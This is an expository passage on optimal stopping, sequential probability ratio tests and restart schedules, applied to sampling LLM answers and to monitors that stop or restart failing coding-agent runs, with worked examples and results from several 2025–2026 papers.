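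If every answer has the same cost and comes from the same distribution, every closed box has the same σ. Under Weitzman's rule, the agent then keeps sampling until an answer scores at least σ. The seller in the first section who paid for each offer faced the same problem, and her threshold of 0.8 solves (1 − σ)²/2 = 0.02.

In practice the system does not know the distribution of scores for a new prompt. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) estimate σ from the scores seen so far and use an upper confidence bound, a value that is probably no lower than the true σ. The system stops when its best score reaches this bound. An estimate that is too high leads to more samples, which help to correct it, but one that is too low would make the system stop before it could discover the mistake.

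They work this out for exponentially distributed scores, whose reservation value σ is μ ln(μ/c), where μ is the mean and c is the cost. With a mean of 1 and a cost of 0.05, σ is about 3. They prove that, as long as the confidence bounds hold, the expected loss from not knowing the distribution is at most about μ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The bounds look unreliable for small samples. The proof caps the margin around the estimated mean at 50%, even after one sample. But a 50% margin around a single draw from an exponential distribution contains the true mean only 38% of the time. Without this cap, the formula would need about 350 samples to reach a 50% margin at 90% confidence. The practical algorithm uses a different bound that the proof does not cover, so only the experiments support it.

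The algorithm must also deal with scores that differ in scale from one prompt to another. A score of 2 may be excellent for one prompt and mediocre for another, so a fixed cost per answer would mean different things. Kalayci and colleagues take the 99th percentile of scores for each prompt as a benchmark κ and convert a score v to an *acceptance rate*

$$\min\left\{\frac{2e^{v}}{e^{v}+e^{\kappa}},\;1\right\}$$

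This conversion comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. The acceptance rate is 1 for an answer at the benchmark, 0.54 at one point below it and 0.24 at two points below. The benchmark is also unknown, so the system estimates it by fitting a curve to the scores above the median. Because only the difference v − κ matters, the conversion corrects for prompts whose scores are all high or all low, but not for a reward model that spreads its scores more widely on some prompts than on others.

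The experiments used 200 prompts, four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. At target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, the adaptive method needed 15% to 35% fewer answers than best-of-N to reach the same average acceptance rate, with the largest reductions at the highest targets. The comparison favored best-of-N, because Kalayci and colleagues chose the best-matching N separately for each prompt. A real system would have to use one N for many prompts and would probably waste more answers.

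The user sets the target in the version that produced this saving, so the result shows the benefit of stopping after a good draw but does not test the estimate of σ. A separate experiment tested that estimate by deducting an amount from the payoff for each answer. The adaptive method's net payoff was close to or higher than that of the best fixed N, and the method did not require finding that N first.

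*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes a Bayesian approach. It assumes that scores are normally distributed with unknown mean and variance, and draws three answers to form an initial belief. It then keeps sampling while the expected gain from further sampling exceeds the cost of another answer. The table compares it with best-of-32 on competition mathematics, using the same reward model for both.

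| Model | Accuracy with 32 answers | Accuracy with adaptive stopping | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

Accuracy fell slightly for all three models, by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points, although Wan and colleagues describe the result as a large saving at the same quality. A rule that weighs quality against cost should produce a small drop like this, since it gives up improvements too small to justify it.

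### When attempts fail together

Attempts at the same task are rarely independent, because if one attempt fails, the next is more likely to fail too. Suppose the agent in the first section's worked example treats each step as a separate box. At the start, a step costs 5 and has a 0.1 chance of earning 100, so its reservation value is 100 − 5/0.1 = 50. An agent that believed the steps were independent would always find another box worth opening. It would never quit, and its losses would have no limit on the half of tasks it cannot solve.

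The agent can avoid this by recalculating the reservation value after each failure. As its belief that the task is solvable falls, the value drops from 50 to 14 after four failures and to −1 after five. The agent quits at that point, which is the optimal time.

Scully and Terenin discuss the same approach in Bayesian optimization, the search for the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. The index takes into account what past observations reveal about the remaining options, but not what the next observation will reveal about the others. For example, the test of solvability in the first section contains no prize, so its reservation value is −5 and an agent following the rule would never run it, even though it was worth 13.5. Still, in the Bayesian optimization benchmarks that Scully and Terenin report, the index did as well as most established methods or better.

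The theory offers only partial guarantees when the boxes' values are correlated. *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021) explains that the best strategy must balance finding a good value quickly against learning about the unopened boxes, and that it may have no short description. *Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2019) gives an efficient method whose cost is within a constant factor of the best partially adaptive strategy, a weaker standard than the best strategy overall. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Gergatsouli and Tzamos, 2023) shows that Weitzman's rule has a better guarantee than earlier methods, and that an agent can apply it using a manageable number of samples from the joint distribution.

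These guarantees are for agents that minimize total cost, and they can be of little use to an agent that maximizes net payoff. Suppose solving a task is worth 100, and the best strategy has an expected total cost of 50, counting a failure as a cost of 100. A strategy with twice that cost is within a factor of two of the best, but its expected net payoff is zero.

### Misleading scores and lost results

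Weitzman's agent sees exactly what a box contains when it opens it, but an agent that has written a proof or a program may only be able to check it imperfectly. If the agent knows how accurate the check is, it can still use Weitzman's rule by replacing each prize with the expected payoff given the result of the check.

Suppose a check passes every correct attempt but also passes a quarter of the wrong ones. An attempt by A that passes is then right only 63% of the time, compared with 94% for B. The reservation values become 4.2 for A and 4.7 for B, so the agent should now try B first. The best plan is worth 4.3, down from 4.8 with a perfect check. An agent that trusted the check completely would still start with A and earn 4.1.

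If nobody knows how accurate the score is, sampling more answers may lead to selecting one that only appears good. In one comparison by Wan and colleagues, which used a different reward model from the one in the table, LLaMA-3.2-3B had a higher average score with 32 answers than with adaptive stopping, but its accuracy was lower (31.0% compared with 32.0%). The difference is small and may be due to chance. Kalayci and colleagues measured quality only by the reward model's scores, so their results can't show whether people would have found the selected answers equally good.

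Being able to return to an earlier result doesn't matter when attempts simply succeed or fail, because the agent takes a success immediately and has no use for a failure. It also doesn't matter for a seller with an unlimited supply of offers from a known distribution, because her threshold never changes.

Being able to go back to an earlier result does matter when the supply is limited. The seller in the first section who could see only three offers, at no cost to her, expected about 0.70 because she could not go back. If she could, she would look at all three and take the best, for an expected price of 0.75. Going back also matters when the agent is still learning the distribution, since a series of poor results can make an earlier one look acceptable. Scully and Terenin cite a proof by Bowers and colleagues that an agent who must take or leave each prize on the spot can still secure at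 least half the optimal payoff, even in the harder problem where it also chooses how to advance each option. A software agent can often avoid this loss by saving a copy of each result that later attempts do not overwrite.

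## Sequential tests that a run is failing

In the first section's worked example, the only evidence that a task might be unsolvable was that the agent had not solved it yet. Most real runs give other signs, such as a search that returns nothing relevant, a program that crashes, or an agent that repeats a command that has already failed. Each sign is weak, so the agent (or a monitor) needs a way to add them up and decide when they justify stopping.

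Abraham Wald designed the sequential probability ratio test in April 1943, according to *Testing randomness* (2019). The test compares two hypotheses, here that the run will fail and that it will succeed. After each observation, the test either ends by accepting one of them or continues with another observation.

### How the test works

Suppose a tool result is useless with probability 0.8 on runs that fail and 0.4 on runs that succeed. A useless result is then twice as likely on a failing run as on a successful one, and a useful result is a third as likely (0.2 against 0.6). The test keeps a running sum of the logarithms of these ratios, so each useless result adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and each useful one subtracts ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

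The sum starts at 0, and the test ends when it crosses one of two boundaries. At the upper boundary the monitor stops the run. At the lower one it clears the run and lets the agent finish. If the user tolerates a probability α of a false stop and a probability β of clearing a run that will fail, Wald's boundaries are

$$\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With 5% false stops and 10% missed failures, the monitor stops the run when the sum of log-likelihood ratios reaches ln 18 = 2.89 and clears it when the sum falls to −2.25. Four useless results in a row bring the sum to 2.77, so the monitor needs five to stop the run. If there is one useful result along the way, it needs six useless ones. Three useful results in a row clear the run.

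Every sequence of results that ends at the upper boundary is at least 18 times as likely on a failing run as on a successful one, so the test is at least 18 times as likely to stop a failing run as a successful one. The probability of stopping a failing run can't exceed 100%, so the probability of stopping a successful one can't exceed 1/18 (5.6%), however long the run lasts.

The true error rates in the example are lower than the tolerated ones, because the sum usually goes past a boundary instead of landing exactly on it. Adding up the probabilities of all possible sequences gives 3.7% false stops and 6.2% missed failures. The test needs 8.6 results on average to decide about a failing run and 6.8 for a successful one. A test that uses a fixed number of results would need 13 to stay within the tolerated error rates.

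Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed, that the distribution under each hypothesis is known, and that there is no limit on the number of observations.

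### What goes wrong in agent runs

An agent's steps depend on one another. Suppose the agent repeats every command, so that each result comes twice. The first five results then include only three distinct ones, so the probability that all five are useless on a successful run is 0.4³, or 6.4%, compared with 1.0% for five independent results. The test would exceed its 5% limit on false stops within five results, because it counts copies as new evidence.

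A likelihood ratio for the whole sequence would avoid the double counting, and the argument for the 1/18 limit would still hold, but the optimality result would not. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that a test with two thresholds is generally suboptimal without conditional independence. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of later theory, explains that Wald's test can still be nearly optimal if the average evidence per observation approaches a constant quickly enough. This condition is plausible for a long stream of sensor readings, but less so for a coding agent that takes fifteen steps.

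A run may end before the test reaches a decision. If the agent in the example gets only ten tool results, the test will still be undecided on 23% of failing runs and 18% of successful ones. If the agent finishes all the undecided runs, the monitor stops only 72% of failing runs, compared with 94% when there is no limit. The boundaries should therefore depend on how many steps are left. *Group sequential hypothesis tests with variable group sizes* (2022) constructs optimal tests for a limited number of stages and obtains the unlimited test by letting that number grow.

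The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 would have to come from past runs and may be wrong for new ones. On harder tasks, even successful runs might produce useless results 61% of the time. The sum would then tend neither to rise nor to fall. The test would need about 12 results on average and stop about 46% of these successful runs. Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem doesn't cover this case, because neither hypothesis is true. *Optimal sequential procedures with Bayes decision rules* (2008) identifies it as a separate problem with its own optimal test.

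### How E-valuator limits false stops

Many monitors check a run repeatedly against a threshold meant for a single check. If each check has a 5% chance of stopping a successful run, and the checks are independent, ten checks will stop about 40% of successful runs. Wald's test avoids this because its limit on false stops applies to all the checks combined.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, provide a similar limit for runs with dependent steps. They start with a verifier, a model that scores the run after each step, and calculate

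$$M_t = \frac{p(\text{scores up to step } t \mid \text{the run fails})}{p(\text{scores up to step } t \mid \text{the run succeeds})}$$

On successful runs, M behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets, so its expected next value is its present value. A gambler who can't go into debt has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α, since otherwise the average wealth would exceed 1. This is Ville's inequality. A monitor that stops the run when M reaches 1/α therefore stops at most a fraction α of successful runs, no matter how often it checks. For α = 5% the threshold is 20, close to the 18 in Wald's test. The monitor has no lower boundary, so it keeps checking until the run ends.

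In practice nobody knows the two distributions. By Bayes' rule, M equals the odds of failure given the scores, divided by the odds of failure at the start. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the odds given the scores with a simple classifier for each step, trained on finished runs. An estimated ratio no longer satisfies Ville's inequality exactly, so they replace 1/α with a threshold learned from other successful runs. To account for repeated checks during a run, they record the highest value that M reached on each of these runs and choose a threshold that few successful runs would ever exceed, with a margin for sampling error.

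With the settings used in the experiments, limiting false stops to 5% requires at least 116 successful runs to set the threshold alone. With fewer, the monitor never stops a run. The guarantee on false stops assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the old ones.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and factual questions. The table shows the results for HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of information, when the limit on false stops was 40%.

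| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, stopping below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a randomized form of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a learned threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The learned threshold kept false stops within the limit for both the score and the ratio, but the ratio detected more than twice as many failures. On the MATH problems, with a limit of 30%, E-valuator rejected failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods.

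E-valuator's savings in computation were modest. In one comparison on MATH, it used 84% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, so the number of tokens per right answer fell by only about 2%. In the best case that Sadhuka and colleagues highlight, the agent kept 90% of its accuracy with 80% of the tokens, which reduced the tokens per right answer by 11%.

A verifier with well-calibrated scores still needs a separate threshold for stopping runs. Its score gives the chance that a run will succeed, which can be very different from the chance that a successful run gets a low score. Sadhuka and colleagues give the example of a verifier that correctly assigns a 0.5% chance of success to 99% of runs and a 50% chance to the rest. A user who wants to stop at most 1% of successful runs might stop every run with a chance below 1%. But this rule would stop about half of the successful runs,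 because about half of all successes come from the large group with low scores.

### Monitors trained on finished runs

Other monitors learn to predict failure directly. Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSTOP*, designed one for agents that run on a laptop, where a failed coding task can use up to 3% of the battery. Their classifier mainly uses the probabilities of the ten least likely tokens at each step, which the agent's model already produces, along with the number of tokens written and how much each step repeats the one before. They trained a separate classifier for each step at which the monitor might act. Each version of the monitor checks a run only once, so repeated checks do not add false stops.

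With a 30-billion-parameter model, AgentStop reduced wasted energy by 15% to 20% while losing less than 5% of the successful runs. Wasted energy here includes energy spent on runs that the monitor stopped by mistake, so stopping too early can increase waste. The savings figures come from curves that show every possible threshold on the test runs, so a user who had to choose the threshold in advance might do worse.

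The predictions behind these savings were weak. AgentStop's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failing run a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, was 0.6 to 0.7, while guessing gives 0.5. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, AgentStop did no better than guessing and had no advantage over simpler rules.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, fine-tuned small language models on coding runs from 4,867 tasks, labelling excerpts from each run by whether the run eventually failed. The main version of their monitor averages the scores of five such models. It checks the agent at the fifth step and every third step after that, using only the last three actions and their results. Like Sadhuka and colleagues, they based the threshold on the highest score of each successful run in a calibration set. They aimed for at most 5% false stops but left no margin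 for sampling error. They calculated what the monitor would have done on finished runs by two agents on the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

| Agent and benchmark | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Verified | 1.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Verified | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Pro | 27.8% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
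| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pro | 8.4% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the same threshold led to 1.0% false stops on Verified and 27.8% on Pro, although the AUC was similar (about 0.62 and 0.61). Most of the increase probably occurred because successful runs on Pro received different scores, which is one of two explanations Liang and colleagues suggest. The other is that longer runs give the monitor more chances to make a mistake, but the median successful run had 13 steps on Verified and 16 on Pro, which adds only one check. A threshold that limits false stops on one set of tasks may therefore do little to limit them on another.

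A more accurate predictor can still lose money if its checks cost more than they save. Claude Opus 5 had the highest AUC in the study (0.75) when it judged Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs on Verified. Stopping the runs it flagged would have saved 16% of the cost of running the agent, but its checks would have added 45%. GPT-5.6 Luna's runs on the same benchmark cost $28.44 in total, while checking them cost $33.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.44 with StopLoss.

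### Stopping runs to measure an agent

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops runs early to estimate an agent's success rate with less computation. One classifier predicts success and another predicts failure. When either is confident enough, the evaluator ends the run and records the prediction as the result. Shi and colleagues train both classifiers on other agents' finished runs on the same benchmark. An agent working on a user's new task would have no such runs to draw on.

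With a confidence threshold of 0.95 on SWE-bench Verified, the method ended 35% of runs early by predicting their outcomes, and 95% of those predictions were right. Agents took 26% fewer steps in total. The measured success rate changed by 1.1 percentage points on average, and the ranking of the 16 agents stayed almost the same.

Errors matter less when measuring a success rate because they can cancel out. With the threshold at 0.75, the method saved 63% of steps but gave the wrong result for about 9.5% of all runs. The measured success rate moved by only 4.1 percentage points on average, since failures recorded as successes partly offset successes recorded as failures. In ordinary use, wrongly stopping a run loses a task the agent would have solved, and an error on another task does not make up for it. Shi and colleagues still recommend running every task to the end when the score will be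 published.

An evaluator can also end a run because it is going well. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the agent made its only change to the code at step 23 of 45 and spent the remaining steps testing. An evaluator with a reference solution can record a success at step 23, but a user without one may need the tests.

### Setting the boundaries from the costs of errors

Limits such as 5% and 10% are conventions, and the best limits depend on what the errors cost. In the earlier example of the well-calibrated verifier, stopping half of all successful runs may be the right choice. If success is worth 100 and finishing a run costs 5, the runs with a 0.5% chance of success return only 0.5 each on average, so the user should stop them all, even though this exceeds any ordinary limit on false stops.

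Wald and Wolfowitz's proof takes costs into account. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) describes it as showing that Wald's test minimizes a weighted sum of the two error probabilities and the two average numbers of observations. If the weights reflect the real costs and how often runs fail, they determine the test's boundaries, which in turn determine the error rates.

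Suppose that success is worth 100, stopping is worth nothing, and the agent must either stop now or finish the run. Finishing subtracts 10 whether or not the run succeeds. Stopping a run that would have succeeded therefore loses 90, and finishing one that fails loses 10, so the agent should stop when the odds of failure exceed 9 to 1. If half of all runs fail, the odds pass that threshold after four useless results in a row, because each one doubles them. The table gives the number of useless results needed in other cases.

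| Cost of finishing the run | 20% of runs fail | 50% of runs fail | 80% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The conventional limits required five in every case. An agent that can decide again after the next result should usually wait for more evidence than the table shows, because of the option value of waiting described earlier.

Liang and colleagues also weigh costs, but they measure the cost per solved task. Let g be the fraction of the running cost that the monitor saves, m the cost of monitoring as a fraction of the original running cost, and r the fraction of successful runs that the monitor stops. The total cost is then multiplied by (1 − g + m) and the number of solved tasks by (1 − r), so the cost per solved task falls when g > m + r.

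This condition implicitly values a solved task at exactly what it cost to produce without the monitor. If a solved task is worth v times that amount, the monitor raises the net payoff only when

$$v < \frac{g-m}{r}$$

For GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Pro, this limit is about 1.6, based on the results above. The monitor reduces the cost per solved task by 24%, but it causes a net loss if a solved task is worth more than about 1.6 times its original cost.

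The limit is higher on SWE-bench Verified, at about 5.5, but the agent's runs cost only about 9 cents per solved task. Over 425 runs, the monitor saved about $1.55 after its own costs and lost three solved tasks, so it was worth using only if a solved task was worth less than about 52 cents. This assumes that a stopped task is never solved later. The loss would be smaller if the agent tried again after an alarm, as it can with FailFast, a similar monitor.

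## Restarting a failed or slow attempt

An agent that stops a failing run can often try the task again. A *clean restart* is a new attempt from the original starting state, with nothing carried over. Despite the lost work, restarting this way finds a solution up to a hundred times faster on average in some problems.

### Heavy-tailed running times

Restarts help most clearly in randomized search. A backtracking solver builds a solution one choice at a time, such as which room to give a class, and undoes recent choices when they lead to a conflict. If several choices look equally good, a randomized solver picks one at random, so its running time varies even on the same problem. In *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997) reported that these running times can have extremely long tails, and believed they were the first to find this in a purely computational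 setting.

In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000), Gomes, Selman and colleagues ran a randomized backtracking solver 10,000 times on a single puzzle, a partly filled Latin square. Half of the attempts needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of attempts finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not finished after a million.

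A running time T is *heavy-tailed* if, for large t,

$$P(T>t) \approx C\,t^{-\alpha}, \qquad 0<\alpha<2$$

where C is a constant. With α = 0.5, for example, an attempt is still about 71% as likely to last beyond 2,000 steps as beyond 1,000, and 71% as likely to last beyond two million as beyond one million. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Gomes and colleagues' estimates of α ranged from 0.10 to 0.67. A real solver must finish eventually because its search tree is finite, but the tree is so large that the average running time kept jumping as they added more attempts.

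Gomes and colleagues attribute the long attempts to unlucky early choices. In many scheduling problems, a few critical tasks largely determine where everything else can go. A solver that places those tasks first finishes quickly, but one that starts with other tasks may make a choice that rules out every solution, then try exponentially many arrangements of the remaining tasks before it returns to that choice. They found no heavy tails on problems without a solution, where the solver has to search everything, or in a local search method that repeatedly modifies a complete assignment.

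### The effect of a cutoff

Suppose the agent restarts whenever an attempt reaches c steps without success. Each attempt then takes min(T, c) steps and succeeds with probability P(T ≤ c). After a failure the agent is back where it began, so the expected total W satisfies

$$W = E[\min(T,c)] + P(T>c)\,W$$

and therefore

$$W = \frac{E[\min(T,c)]}{P(T\le c)}$$

This assumes that restarting has no overhead and that attempts are independent. For example, an attempt might end at step 10 half the time and at step 1,000 the other half.

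| Cutoff | Chance that an attempt finishes | Expected total steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Never finishes |
| 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 110 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 510 |
| None | 1 | 505 |

A cutoff of 10 steps reduces the average from 505 steps to 20. A cutoff of 500 steps is slightly worse than none, because the agent keeps waiting long after a quick finish is possible, then abandons the attempt halfway to the slow finish.

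Restarts also remove heavy tails. The expected total can't exceed c/P(T ≤ c), even if T has an infinite mean, and the chance of needing more than k attempts shrinks exponentially with k. On the Latin square, a cutoff of one backtrack would bring the expected total to two backtracks or fewer. Without restarts, the expected total is at least 500 backtracks, because the slowest 0.5% of attempts alone contribute that much.

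Restarting at a cutoff can help even when almost every attempt is slow. On a timetable for 16 sports teams, the median attempt took over two million backtracks, but about 1% took fewer than 10,000. Restarting after every 10,000 backtracks would therefore find a solution in about a million backtracks on average.

### Choosing a cutoff without knowing the distribution

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that if the agent knows the distribution of T, the best strategy uses the same cutoff every time. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) gives a short argument for this. The agent learns nothing new about the distribution from a failed attempt, so it faces the same problem as before, and the same cutoff is still best.

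Usually the agent doesn't know the distribution of completion times. Doubling the cutoff after each failure can then be much worse than keeping it fixed. Suppose an attempt finishes in one second with probability 0.01 and otherwise never finishes. A fixed cutoff of one second takes 100 seconds on average. With doubling, each further attempt is 99% as likely to be needed as the one before but takes twice as long, so the expected time is infinite.

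Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman's solution is the sequence of cutoffs 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, and so on. To extend it, the agent repeats the whole sequence so far and then adds the next power of two. The first 15 cutoffs contain eight 1s, four 2s, two 4s and one 8, so the agent allots 8 steps in total to each length. The agent keeps returning to short cutoffs as it tries longer ones, so it never commits to one guess about the right cutoff.

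If restarting at the best fixed cutoff takes L steps on average, the sequence takes at most a constant times L log L. The logarithm appears because the agent divides its time about equally among cutoffs that are powers of two, and only about log L of them matter. An agent that doesn't know the distribution can't improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor. Ashur and Har-Peled obtain the same bound with high probability from a simpler rule, which picks each cutoff t at random with probability proportional to 1/t².

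In the example with 10 and 1,000 steps, the sequence takes about 137 steps on average, compared with 20 for the best cutoff and 505 without restarts. Most of the excess comes from attempts that are too short to succeed. If one unit in the sequence stands for 10 steps instead of one, the average falls to about 22. Even a rough idea of how long a successful attempt takes is therefore valuable. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith) gives methods for learning a schedule from past problems.

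### Why a falling hazard favors restarting

Write λᵤ for the hazard at step u, the chance of success there if no earlier step has succeeded. If an attempt has reached step t and r steps of budget remain, continuing succeeds with probability

$$1-\prod_{u=t+1}^{t+r}(1-\lambda_u)$$

and a fresh attempt succeeds with probability

$$1-\prod_{u=1}^{r}(1-\lambda_u)$$

Whether an agent should restart depends on how the hazard, the chance of finishing at the next step given that the attempt hasn't finished yet, changes over the course of an attempt. If the hazard falls, a new attempt is more likely than the current one to finish within a given number of steps, so the agent should restart. If it is constant, restarting makes no difference. If it rises, as when an attempt is equally likely to finish at any step up to a known limit, the agent should continue.

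When running times have a long tail, an attempt that has already run for a long time has a low hazard, meaning it is unlikely to finish in the next moment. Wörz and Lorenz prove in *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms* (2021) that restarting at some cutoff reduces the expected time for any long-tailed distribution that meets mild technical conditions. In *Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts* (Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025), restarts made robot motion planning at least three times faster in many cases where running times were unstable, but gave no advantage on a task where running times were stable.

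The hazard can also fall for a reason that restarting does not fix. In the first section's worked example, it fell only because the agent increasingly doubted that it could do the task at all. That doubt applies equally to a fresh attempt at the same task, so restarting gains nothing. Gomes and colleagues avoided this confusion by measuring thousands of attempts at one problem, where any variation must come from the solver's own choices. An agent that pools its records across easy and hard tasks will see a falling hazard even if restarting helps with none of them.

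No cutoff is best for every distribution of finishing times. Jain and Vedam prove this with two cases in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026). Suppose an agent has a budget of 30 steps and restarts any attempt that hasn't finished by step 10. If every attempt would finish at step 11, the cutoff reduces the success rate from 100% to zero. If an attempt finishes at step 10 half the time and otherwise never, the cutoff raises the success rate from 50% to 87.5%. An agent that has worked for ten steps without success can't tell from that fact alone which case it is in.

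### Acting on a failure alarm

A monitor like the one described in the previous section can use more than the number of steps. Jain and Vedam work out when restarting a run after the monitor raises an alarm increases the success rate. Suppose a run would succeed with probability q if left alone, and a fresh attempt would succeed with probability p within the remaining budget. The alarm goes off on a fraction τ of the runs that would fail and a fraction φ of the runs that would succeed.

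Restarting a run that would have failed gains a success with probability p, and this happens in a fraction (1 − q)τ of cases. Restarting a run that would have succeeded loses that success with probability 1 − p, in a fraction qφ of cases. The change in the success rate is therefore

$$G = (1-q)\,\tau\,p \;-\; q\,\varphi\,(1-p)$$

Suppose that half of the runs would succeed and the alarm is right 90% of the time on both kinds of run. Then G = 0.5p − 0.05. If fresh attempts never succeed (p = 0), acting on the alarm lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points. It makes no difference at p = 0.1 and raises the success rate by 35 points at p = 0.8. The alarm is 90% accurate in every case, so its accuracy alone isn't enough to decide whether to act on it.

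The break-even value is the chance that a run would have succeeded despite the alarm, here 0.05 out of 0.5, or 10%. The agent should restart when a fresh attempt has a better chance of success than that.

The gain of 35 points also overstates the alarm's value. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, an agent that restarted every run without consulting the alarm would gain 30 points, so the alarm adds only 5.

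The formula holds for one task at a time. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks on every attempt and never solves the other half. Averaged over all tasks, q and p are both 0.5, and the formula gives a gain of 20 points. The true gain is zero, because restarting doesn't change the outcome of any task. Jain and Vedam therefore estimate p and q separately for each task before averaging.

### The same cutoff on two models

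Jain and Vedam collected 194 runs on 19 problems from SWE-bench Verified, all of them bugs in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. In the first stage, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each made five attempts at seven problems, with up to 30 model calls per attempt. After each action, a separate program tested whether the bug was fixed. Jain and Vedam used these records to calculate what would have happened if the agent had restarted after a fixed number of calls, with 30 calls in total.

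| Model | One attempt of 30 calls | Restart after 16 calls | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.86% | 85.14% | +2.29 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.57% | 26.29% | −42.29 points |

Luna's successful attempts were short, averaging 5 to 12 calls depending on the problem. On six of the seven problems, DeepSeek's averaged about 20 or more, so a cutoff at 16 stopped most of them before they could finish. The Luby sequences that Jain and Vedam tried solved nothing with DeepSeek because none included a long enough attempt within 30 calls. This is consistent with the logarithmic guarantee, which limits the expected time to a solution but doesn't ensure one before a fixed deadline.

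Luna's gain came from a single attempt. On one problem, four attempts finished early, while the fifth was still running at call 16 and later failed. A fresh attempt at that point would have had a 4 in 5 chance of finishing in the remaining 14 calls. Since this was one of five attempts on one of seven problems, the gain is 1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5 = 2.29%.

The gain did not appear on new problems. Luna solved seven of them so quickly that the cutoff never took effect. On five harder ones, it succeeded once in 25 attempts, at call 23, so a cutoff at call 16 would have prevented that success. Over all 19 problems, the cutoff lowered Luna's success rate by 0.21 points.

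Jain and Vedam then tested whether the data could show which choice was better for any particular problem. At six points during the runs, they calculated confidence intervals for the success rates of continuing and restarting, and certified a choice only if the intervals did not overlap. They could not certify a choice in any of the 103 comparisons in which at least one attempt was still running. This is weak evidence about restarts themselves, because there were only five attempts per problem. Under their procedure, even showing that a success rate is below 10% would require 90 attempts that all failed.

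Restarting a run that has already broken down is safer than stopping one that is still going, because it can't cut off an attempt that would have succeeded. When Jain and Vedam gave Luna 60 calls on four hard problems, 17 of 20 attempts ended early because the model produced three invalid tool calls in a row. Using the leftover calls for new attempts raised the estimated success rate from 5% to 9%.

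### Offering the old edits to a fresh run

A failed attempt at a coding task may leave some useful changes to the code. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, tested whether a new attempt can use them. Their monitor, FailFast, is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the task and the agent's last eight steps. When it raises an alarm, the same agent starts again without the old conversation. The agent can inspect, apply or ignore the stopped run's edits, which the prompt describes as unverified.

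Wang and colleagues tested restarts on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with five runs per task. They set the monitor that stops runs to tolerate about 25% false stops, which would be far too many if stopped runs were not restarted. With Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8% when the new run had access to the old edits, but only to 66.8% with a clean restart.

The published rates show where the difference comes from. The monitor stopped about 39 of every 100 runs, of which 23 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded.

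| Per 100 runs | Clean restart | Restart with old edits offered |
|---|---|---|
| Failures turned into successes | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Successes turned into failures | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Net gain | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra tokens, after savings from stopping early | 18% | 44% |

Rescuing runs that the monitor wrongly stopped accounts for about three of the five points separating the two methods. Many of those runs had probably already made most of the right changes. The system also let a stopped run finish its current edit, which reduced the share of wrongly stopped runs that the agent lost from 18.8% to 8.8%.

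The clean restarts also show why Jain and Vedam's formula needs a separate p for each task. A fresh attempt succeeded on about 20% of the stopped runs that would have failed, but on about 73% of those that would have succeeded. When the monitor was right to stop a run, the agent usually failed the task again after restarting.

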